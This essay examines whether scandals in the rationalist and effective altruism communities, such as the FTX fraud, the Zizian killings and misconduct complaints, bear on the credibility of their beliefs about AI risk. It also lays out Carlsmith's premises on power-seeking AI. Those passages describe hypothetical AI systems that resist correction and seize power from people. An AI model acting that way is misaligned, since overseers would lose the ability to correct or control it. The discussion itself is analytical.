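# Community scandals as evidence about the reliability of AI risk beliefs

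## The communities, the risk beliefs and the episodes

Concern about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) developed in a fairly small social world. In the early 2000s, a few writers and philosophers began to argue that machines more capable than people could end human control of the future. Two movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism, took up the argument, funded research on it and trained researchers. The same social world has since had a series of scandals: the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, several coercive groups (police link one of them to killings), and complaints of sexual misconduct and mistreatment at work. Critics take the scandals as evidence that people in this world trust one another too readily, and conclude that their beliefs about AI deserve less credence.

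The AI risk beliefs are that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that the chance of this is high enough to act on now. A person can hold the first belief without the second.

### The argument behind the beliefs

The core argument, roughly, starts with AI companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, and that pursue objectives over long periods. Developers train a neural network until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its objectives in by hand, which leaves open what the system will pursue when circumstances change. A system can reach almost any objective more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and avoids modification. A capable system with the wrong objective would therefore have a reason to resist correction and take power from people, and if it were capable enough, people could not take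 the power back.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke a version of this into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
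4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very costly results (Carlsmith suggests damage above a trillion dollars).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise gets a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, and multiplying these probabilities gives the estimate. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

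Multiplying the probabilities makes the result very sensitive to the judgement behind each one. Six premises at 60 per cent each (round numbers for illustration, not Carlsmith's) give about 5 per cent, while six at 70 per cent give about 12 per cent and six at 90 per cent give about 53 per cent. So people who agree on the structure of the argument can still reach very different estimates. In *The Problem*, the research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments step in aggressively and soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the related idea of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It says only that expert opinion on the likelihood of this "varies greatly".

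None of the six premises is about the people who believe them, but the probabilities are personal estimates. A reader who cannot check these estimates has to decide how far to trust whoever made them. If the scandals bear on AI risk at all, they most likely matter to that decision.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and professional researchers

The rationalist community is the network that formed around the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with its centre in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky's essays on how to think, known as the Sequences, began on a group blog in 2006 and became the starting material for LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded in early 2009. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he wanted to promote better reasoning and also to build a self-sustaining culture that would free him for AI safety research and keep supplying new researchers.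 MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit he had founded under another name in 2000, studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI and now argues for an international halt to its development. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a 2012 spin-off from MIRI, runs workshops that teach techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. Yudkowsky was worried about AI before the community existed, so its social life may explain how the worry spread and why it lasted, but not how he first came to have it.

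Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in Oxford with two colleagues in 2012, builds and supports the movement. EA's largest funder of AI safety work, long known as Open Philanthropy, announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The funder began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

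EA first drew public attention for malaria nets and other cheap ways of saving lives, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016. People disagree about whether this was a change of direction. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that AI was the leaders' real cause from the start and that they used global poverty to recruit people. The old forum posts she collects show prominent figures ranking AI risk above poverty by 2012 and 2013, and some of them advising others to keep quiet about it in public. The posts are weaker evidence about ordinary donors, who may have cared only about malaria.

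Professional AI safety researchers work in the field at AI companies, universities, nonprofits or government institutes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then to a more conventional technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covers problems such as side effects and systems that game their reward. Many in the profession have no tie to either movement. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of AI safety and AI ethics research, drew its safety papers from a list of organisations that includes Meta, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as well as nonprofits closer to EA. An academic who attended a safety event in October 2026 writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that university researchers are still somewhat more cautious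 than others about speculating on the future, a habit left over from the "AI winters", when earlier promises had damaged AI's reputation.

Rationalists share an approach to thinking, effective altruists share a moral project, and safety researchers share an occupation. Many people in Berkeley belong to all three groups, but someone who gives to a malaria charity on EA advice may never have read LessWrong.

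### How the groups came to share so much

Part of the explanation is exclusion. The Montreal professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values, as "very fringe". People who could not pursue the subject in a computer science department built their own training programmes, found their own donors and published on their own websites. Researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years also saw little point in waiting months for a journal.

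The money came from few funders. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer has criticised the field's closeness. By July 2022, LessWrong and the team that runs it, Lightcone Infrastructure, had received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million from the FTX Future Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The Future Fund was the grant-making body of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Funding has since broadened somewhat. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the UK government's AI Security Institute as a grantmaker alongside Coefficient Giving.

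Staff also moved between organisations that were linked by funding. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, EA's careers service. The Center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at a US government AI centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, but the ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

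Home life and work overlap as well. Rationalists in the Bay Area set up group houses, starting with Benton House, which aimed to recruit talented young newcomers, and some researchers live with, date and socialise with one another almost exclusively. When the rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with the community's troubled groups, for example, the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child, as Brennan discloses in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Online, many alignment researchers post first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where a new author must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in the field is not enough.

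Insularity is the degree to which members of a group get their information, money, friends and approval from one another. Near the Bay Area centre, it is high in all four respects. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the overlapping circles as one "epistemic community" that maintains shared values and methods of producing knowledge through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. That seems right for the core but too strong for the whole profession, since many people now work on safety for companies and governments. Even the membership of individuals is contested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the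 Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, then described him as a long-standing member of an EA network that had helped to orchestrate the publicity.

### The episodes in order of date

The "Zizians" in this list are a loose group of vegan anarchists around a blogger known as Ziz. The dates of events involving them come mainly from a newsletter article by the journalist Max Read.

- 2010s: Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, where people later described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs.
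- November 2019: Ziz and three associates in masks barricaded the entrance to a CFAR reunion, and police arrested all four.
- 2021: Zoe Curzi, formerly of the research nonprofit Leverage Research, published an account of long group sessions there in which colleagues tried to rid one another of "demons".
- 2021: Jessica Taylor, prompted by Curzi, published an account of psychotic breaks and of estrangement from family and friends around MIRI and CFAR.
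- November 2022: FTX went bankrupt, and its Future Fund dissolved.
- November 2022: A Zizian stabbed the group's landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword during a dispute over eviction, and Lind shot two of the group, one of whom died.
- Winter of 2022–23: Pennsylvania police investigating the killing of Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a friend of Ziz, arrested Ziz for obstruction.
- 2023: Women in the Bay Area told reporters, among them Ellen Huet of Bloomberg, about sexual misconduct by men in the rationalist and EA communities.
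- September 2023: Ben Pace of Lightcone published complaints from two former workers at Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, and Nonlinear disputed them.
- November 2023: A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.
- January 2025: An attacker stabbed Lind to death in California, and three days later a US border agent and a follower of Ziz died in a shootout in Vermont.

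### Who counts as a member

None of these communities keeps a membership roll, and how much a scandal reflects on them depends on the wrongdoer's relationship to them. A member takes part and is accepted by others as a participant. A former member has left, sometimes in anger. An expelled person has been shut out, which without a roll means bans from events and public warnings. Other people and organisations are connected only by a grant. A university laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving, for example, may share none of its donor's views.

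Bankman-Fried is hard to describe as an outside donor, because he had adopted "earning to give", the idea of making a fortune in order to donate it, from MacAskill himself. Leverage Research was at the edge of the rationalist community. Brennan reports that its staff had to justify their employer at rationalist parties, and so went to fewer of them. Maximilian Snyder, whom police arrested after Lind's death, fits none of the categories well, since he seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

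People also change position. Ziz moved to the Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety and attended CFAR workshops. By 2019 she was a declared opponent of CFAR, after a senior figure there had told her that she would probably do the cause more harm than good. After the barricade, people in the community put up a website to warn others about her. The killings came later, though Read reports that one of her friends had alledgedly died by suicide in 2018, during experiments in putting half the brain to sleep. Critics and defenders of the community can both cite facts here, since she learned many of her ideas among rationalists and they had disowned her years before the first killing. It is better to classify people by their relation to the community at the time of the conduct, and to ask what those with influence over them knew by then. Classifying them by where they ended up would flatter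 the community, because any group looks clean once it disowns its offenders, and counting everyone who ever attended a workshop would be just as unfair to the community.

### From the episodes to a judgement

The first step is to identify the critics' argument, because different versions need different facts. The charge that EA leaders are bad judges of character depends on what they knew about Bankman-Fried, while the charge that belief in AI doom drives people to violence depends on what the Zizians believed and why they acted. The next step is to assess the record, since a criminal conviction, an anonymous complaint to a reporter and a former employee's blog post are not equally strong evidence. Fraud and abuse also occur in churches, companies and universities, so even an established record has to be compared with the base rate, which is how often such things happen in comparable groups.

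Even an unusually high rate of failure would count against the risk beliefs only if the failures and the beliefs had a common cause. That cause could be a habit of deference, which means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without checking the reasons. If there is a common cause, the last step is to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable these scandals would be if the community's beliefs about AI were unreliable than if they were sound. A ratio near one would barely change an estimate of AI risk.

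## What critics infer from the scandals

Critics use at least five arguments to draw conclusions about AI from the scandals. The arguments rest on different premises, but many critics use several at once. The word "cult" makes this easy because it suggests poor judgement, dishonesty, isolation, harmful doctrine and unfitness for power all together.

### Five arguments

The *judgement argument*, which the economist Tyler Cowen made soon after FTX collapsed, starts from a danger close to home.

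1. Leading figures in the community missed a serious risk close to them, although they had good information and strong reasons to look.
2. People who misjudge nearby risks probably misjudge distant and unfamiliar ones too.
3. Therefore their estimates of AI risk deserve less weight.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because judging a donor's character and predicting how a trained neural network will behave may be separate skills. Also, someone who overlooked a fraud underestimated a danger, whereas critics want to show that the same person overestimates the danger from AI. A critic can answer that both errors come from one fault, such as too much confidence in whatever one's friends think, but that is an extra premise that needs its own evidence.

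The *honesty argument* is about character.

1. Some people in the community have lied to the public or abused others.
2. People who do such things may well lie about other matters when they have something to gain.
3. Therefore nobody should believe what they say about AI.

This argument is strong against testimony, where the reason to believe a claim is that someone says it is true. If the only evidence for a danger is a researcher's word about a private conversation inside a company, the researcher's honesty matters a great deal, but it matters much less for an experiment that others can repeat. Abuse also doesn't establish dishonesty, since a man who mistreats women may be sincere about AI. The first premise is about particular individuals, so the conclusion covers only them unless a critic can show that others knew and kept quiet.

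The *closed-network argument* does not require anyone to have done wrong.

1. Most people who hold the AI risk beliefs took them from a small group whom they know, admire or depend on for money.
2. A person who takes a belief on trust adds no new evidence for it.
3. Therefore the number of believers shows little about whether the beliefs are true.

Insiders had worried about this kind of deference for years. Carla Zoe Cremer criticized it, and so did the anonymous *Doing EA Better*. The scandals add an example of misplaced trust. If members vouched for Bankman-Fried because other members did, they may have accepted forecasts about AI in the same way. The conclusion is modest, though. If ten researchers all defer to an eleventh, their agreement adds no evidence to the eleventh's opinion, which may still be right.

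The *harmful-ideas argument* blames the doctrine.

1. Ideas common in the community, such as the idea that enormous future stakes can outweigh ordinary moral rules, led some members to fraud, coercion or violence.
2. The AI risk beliefs depend on those ideas or encourage them.
3. Therefore spreading the AI risk beliefs is dangerous.

The scandals do not show that the beliefs are false, although some critics go further and conclude that they do. True beliefs can lead people to cause harm, as when a crowd correctly believes that a theatre is on fire and crushes people at the exit. The first five of Carlsmith's six premises are predictions about AI systems and the people who build them, and a prediction does not become less likely because somebody did something terrible after hearing it. The sixth premise involves moral ideas, as does the judgement that the chance of catastrophe is high enough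 to act on now.

Last, the *policy argument* sets the truth about AI aside.

1. People who set AI policy should have sound judgement, answer to the public and have no serious conflicts of interest.
2. The scandals show that leading people in this community fall short.
3. Therefore they should not set AI policy, however dangerous AI may be.

Proof that AI is very dangerous would not refute the objection to giving the community's members power. If anything, it would make giving power to the wrong people more harmful. But somebody has to make policy, and the objection applies equally to AI companies whose founders and staff come from the same circles. A reader who accepts it has as much reason to want outsiders to regulate those companies as to want the community's activists kept out of government.

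So the judgement, honesty and closed-network arguments are relevant to whether AI is dangerous, but only indirectly, because they reduce how much a reader can learn from what the community says. The harmful-ideas argument, as far as it is valid, is about the side effects of holding a belief. The policy argument is only about whom to trust with power. The judgement and honesty arguments are also relevant to that question, more directly than to whether AI is dangerous.

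### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

All five arguments were circulating within weeks of 8 September 2026, when Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his farewell post, which had more than 100 million views within a day, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026) recounts in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that Coxon gave up his shares in the company by leaving two months before they vested.

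Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right and put the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet. More than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Elon Musk, who is building a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy-op", or staged propaganda.

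The early coverage treated Coxon as a witness. According to the headline on Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, he quit in alarm at what he had seen in three years "at the lab". But he spent most of those years at OpenAI, and accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out a week after the resignation. Goertzel had accepted the story more or less as reported before he and his son looked into Coxon's past.

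They found that in 2021, before Coxon had worked on any leading AI model, he held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship from a Good Ventures programme for people concerned with the long-term future. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, writes in his column *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that the *Wall Street Journal* then reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist scene.

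Coxon's post claimed that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone, and that they have good reason to believe it. He was well placed to know what they believed, and Hubinger's reply supports that claim. His past matters for the second claim, because he was already worried when he arrived at the labs.

### Goertzel on who goes to work at the labs

Goertzel relies mainly on the closed-network argument, and his best point is about selection. For years 80,000 Hours has advised talented young people who want to make a difference to take jobs at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and change them from within, which Goertzel concedes "isn't a stupid idea". If many followed the advice, the number of people at those companies who worry about AI risk partly reflects who applied.

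Suppose that 40 of a lab's 100 researchers fear catastrophe. If all 100 arrived undecided, then something about the work alarmed 40 per cent of them, which should worry anyone. If 30 of the 40 arrived already afraid, the work alarmed only 10 of the other 70, or about 14 per cent. The continued fear of those 30 is also some evidence, because the work could have reassured them but didn't. The real figures would be worth having.

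Goertzel is less convincing when he says that the movement planned the publicity. He infers this largely from Coxon's connections, the timing of the resignation and the advice from 80,000 Hours, and says the timing "probably" was no coincidence. The scholarship is also uncertain. The $20,159 figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel himself calls the exact amount "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. A scholarship would show that Coxon cared about the far future before he joined a lab, but not that anyone told him when to leave.

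Goertzel also does not call Coxon a liar. He thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt and his technical skill genuine, so he is not making the honesty argument, at least about the fear itself. He notes that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do public communication in the style of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Goertzel does make the harmful-ideas argument in passing. He says that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues used longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, as an excuse for hurting people in the present. He adds that it would be unfair to blame all of EA for this, but that the connection is no coincidence.

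The order of events that Goertzel holds against Coxon has also been used to defend warnings about AI risk. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to people who think AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price or win favourable regulation. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is a good answer to the charge of salesmanship, but it doesn't answer Goertzel's objection, because the leaders' early warnings also came before they had seen the systems.

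Alexander has better evidence against the closed-network argument in the same essay. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Researchers did not need a connection to Yudkowsky to be included, so the worry has clearly spread well beyond Berkeley. The survey does not show how it spread, and an academic with no company ties may still have picked it up from people who read LessWrong.

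### Duncan, Torres and Gyges on trust and power

Duncan, a software engineer, writes that judging Coxon's warning requires understanding the people making it. In his account, alumni of one internet subculture staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations that decide what "AI safety" means. He says friendships, grants, marriages and love affairs connect people across these institutions, but he describes this as a social scene, not a secret society. That strengthens his case, because a conflict of interest doesn't require a conspiracy. An evaluator who has to report that a company's model is unsafe, or that a fellow evaluator's test is worthless, may share a house or a funder with the person the finding would hurt.

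Duncan also describes an evening in December 2025 when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for the rationalists' winter solstice ceremony, which had a choir of 28. The chandeliers went out one by one, and at the darkest point the organiser's voice broke as he told the room that he did not think they were going to make it. Raymond Arnold, who founded the ceremony and helps to run LessWrong, put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent. This is suggestive evidence for the closed-network argument, because a person who shares songs, grief and a livelihood with others who hold a belief will find that belief hard to give up. But people facing a real danger would hold ceremonies too, so a reader cannot tell from the ceremony which kind of group this is. Duncan mostly makes a version of the policy argument, complaining that these people ask for public trust on AI regulation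 while so few outsiders can check them.

Émile Torres once worked among researchers on existential risk. In 2019, when a colleague at a Cambridge research centre called effective altruism "the devil", Torres strongly disagreed, but came to agree a few months later. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, now calls the movement a dangerous cult. The essay's first argument is that the movement's leaders are dishonest. Torres accuses MacAskill and other leaders of deliberately spreading a false story about Bankman-Fried's modest life while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. Torres says the leaders also misled the public about themselves. MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income, but did not mention a publicity budget for his book that a whistleblower put at up to $10 million. The Centre for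 Effective Altruism's parent organisation bought an $18.5 million country house near Oxford, and most members learned of it only after Torres posted about it.

These charges differ in strength. MacAskill could give away half his income while other people paid to promote his book, so his silence about the budget was at worst an omission. The story about Bankman-Fried was false, but the people who repeated it lied only if they knew that. Even a proven lie about a donor's lifestyle would weaken trust in the person who told it, but not in researchers who never met Bankman-Fried.

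Torres also makes the harmful-ideas argument, which at least involves a chain of events that can be examined. MacAskill, who met Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to earn to give, had written that such a career could be worthwhile even at what he called "immoral organizations", because the money would do more good than the job did harm. In Torres's view, someone who learns to excuse a harmful job by its proceeds has already learned the reasoning that excuses fraud. The idea could plausibly lead to fraud in this way, but it cannot be sufficient on its own, because many people have taken high-paid jobs to donate without stealing from anyone. Torres's practical worry is about power. The essay appeared before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which Torres expected to send billions of dollars to EA causes.

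*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) makes the policy argument and almost no other, opening with the statement that "these people shouldn't make policy". The insult in the title does little to support this conclusion, because what consenting adults do in private has no bearing on their fitness to advise a senator, and allegations of coercion have to be judged case by case. Gyges's points about influence are much stronger. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who funded them. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), partly because he was "critical in the decision to start openai".

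If Altman is right, Yudkowsky spent about two decades warning about superhuman AI and helped bring its leading developers into existence. That is a poor result by his own standards and a reason to be cautious about his policy advice, regardless of the scandals. Gyges also quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, which urged nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if necessary to stop large AI training runs. Someone who is nearly certain that such training would kill everyone can defend that trade, but someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent would probably find it reckless. The more drastic a proposal is, the more its merits depend on its author's estimate of the risk, and the more reason there is to seek other people's estimates.

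Gyges is wrong to treat everyone else in AI safety as, in effect, a smokescreen for this core group. Many safety researchers have no tie to the group, and Gyges counts denials of Yudkowsky's influence as typical of people under it, so an independent researcher has no way to show independence. One of Gyges's own examples also counts against the title, because it shows someone with a low opinion of the group still considering its ideas. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon used the same "sex cult" insult about Yudkowsky's circle, but in the same exchange called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and said he took him quite seriously.

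### Marshall on absurd ideas and real dangers

Marshall published his column in Talking Points Memo on 17 September, during what he called a global freakout. He admits that, like most readers, he lacks the expertise to say how dangerous AI is. He groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL" and finds their popular versions "absurd and nonsensical". It gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people who fear extinction come from that world. But he doesn't conclude that AI is safe: "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

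He is right to stop there. Calling AI safe because the people who fear it are foolish would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false merely because of where it came from. Marshall can pause without committing this fallacy, because the quality of the messengers is part of the evidence for someone who cannot check the argument. If that reader believed in the danger only on the community's word, and now trusts that word less, their estimate of the danger should move back towards what it would have been without the community. That estimate may still be quite high for a reader who has also heard from worried academics.

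Johnston (2026) claimed in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated promoted much of the backlash.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known exchange of the autumn began on 20 September, when Alexander used X to challenge the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker had doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. In a second post, Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or helped others say, that believers fear AI only because they are male, that they are paranoid, and that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles".

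If anyone infers that people are untrustworthy because they live unconventionally, that inference is weaker than any of the five arguments. The honesty argument starts from lies or abuse, and living in a group house or having several partners is neither. Living arrangements and relationships are relevant only when they involve ties between colleagues or between a funder and an applicant, and then only because of those ties.

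Pinker (2026) replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He declined the debate because, he said, such events reward clever lines and dominance. He said that he admired Alexander and had never called him names, and he apologised for any accidental offence. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most of the extinction scenarios, but insisted that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. He said his case rested on arguments about AI. The first was that believers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

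An earlier statement complicates the denial a little. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a March post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Pinker as saying that the people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. The habit was to start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning by adding one doubtful assumption after another. This is mostly a criticism of reasoning, which a reader can test against Carlsmith's six premises or any other version of the argument. But the remark about membership counts against the beliefs only if the community's record does. Pinker had therefore used the community as part of his case, though he did not attack Alexander personally or mention lifestyles there.

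Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and promised to impugn Pinker's honour after dealing with his arguments, so he too made character part of the dispute. He answered that his case about intelligence does not depend on any doubtful philosophy. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent again, and nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists find a general factor behind people's different mental abilities, and researchers have reported something similar in rats, primates and birds. AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

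He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, Pinker guessed they would not, and GPT-4 managed it easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. This applies the judgement argument to a sceptic, and it is stronger than the version based on FTX because the past forecasts and the present question are about the same subject. But Pinker's errors were about how capable AI would become, which corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise. They are much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will seek power, which is the subject of the third and fourth premises.

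In his second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, from late November, Pinker (2026) opened with the biological weapons in *AI 2027* alongside Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He pointed out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away, though he granted that their median dates were somewhat later. His ridicule is a stronger objection to the scenario than to the estimates. One detailed story can be very improbable even if the general outcome is not, because that outcome can come about in many other ways.

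The probabilities are a fairer target. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker called them "moods with decimal points". Pinker returned to the theme in a podcast four days after his letter. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) introduces the podcast by asking where such precise-sounding odds come from and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Critics can put both questions to Alexander or Carlsmith without knowing where they live or who their friends are.

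Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what would happen if an AI system turned against people. Pinker is reassured that it would depend on people for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things themselves.

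## The FTX collapse as a test of judgement

The judgement argument relies on FTX more than the critics' other four arguments do. Several people who shaped EA's work on AI knew Bankman-Fried well, and some of them helped give away his money. How much his fraud counts against their judgement depends on what they could have known about him and when.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried controlled two businesses that should have kept their money apart. Alameda Research, a trading firm he co-founded in 2017, bet on cryptocurrencies. FTX, the exchange he started in 2019, held customers' deposits while they traded, and he told them their money was safe.

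The deposits reached Alameda in two ways. First, FTX initially had no bank account of its own, so customers wired dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent much of the money. Second, FTX's software gave Alameda privileges that ordinary customers did not have, according to testimony by Gary Wang, who co-founded the exchange. Alameda's balance could fall below zero, so it could withdraw money it did not own. When cryptocurrency prices fell in mid-2022 and lenders wanted their loans back, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money.

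On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them all, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). In its sentencing memorandum, the U.S. government (2024) said that only a handful of cases had ever involved thefts this large.

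On 12 June 2026, three federal appeal judges upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction in the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). He had argued that the jury should have heard more about his investments, which he said were sound enough to repay everyone eventually. The judges replied that this would not have helped him. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes their reasoning that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. They also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion, but acknowledged that many victims "may be made whole", as Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction* reports.

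Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan had already refused him a new trial in April, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture, as Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, but Molly White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he asked for the kind that follows a completed sentence, which would restore rights such as voting but would not get him out of prison. As of early December 2026, the conviction and the 25-year sentence stand.

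The money recovered for FTX's customers is no evidence that anyone had good reason to trust Sam Bankman-Fried. The bankruptcy managers have recovered a great deal, partly by selling a stake in Anthropic that had risen sharply in value, and a defender of the people who trusted him might say that their trust was less misplaced than it looked in 2022. But that investment succeeded by luck, and he made it with money stolen from customers, who never agreed to fund his investments.

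### A donor from inside the movement

Effective altruists helped Bankman-Fried make the money that they later took from him. TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes Alameda as an EA project from the start. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two planned to donate half the profits. Almost all the early staff came from the movement, as did the first capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety, lent Ether (a cryptocurrency) worth $110 million. TIME's sources thought that Alameda would otherwise have needed months to raise nearly as much, and on worse terms. Fraud often spreads through groups whose members trust one another, and Alameda raised its first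 capital through that trust before any fraud had begun, according to the prosecutors' dating.

Bankman-Fried also sat on the Centre's board until 2019. His relationship with MacAskill was personal as well as philosophical. In August 2022 he hosted a dinner for MacAskill's new book at an expensive New York restaurant and called him "my friend" in the invitation.

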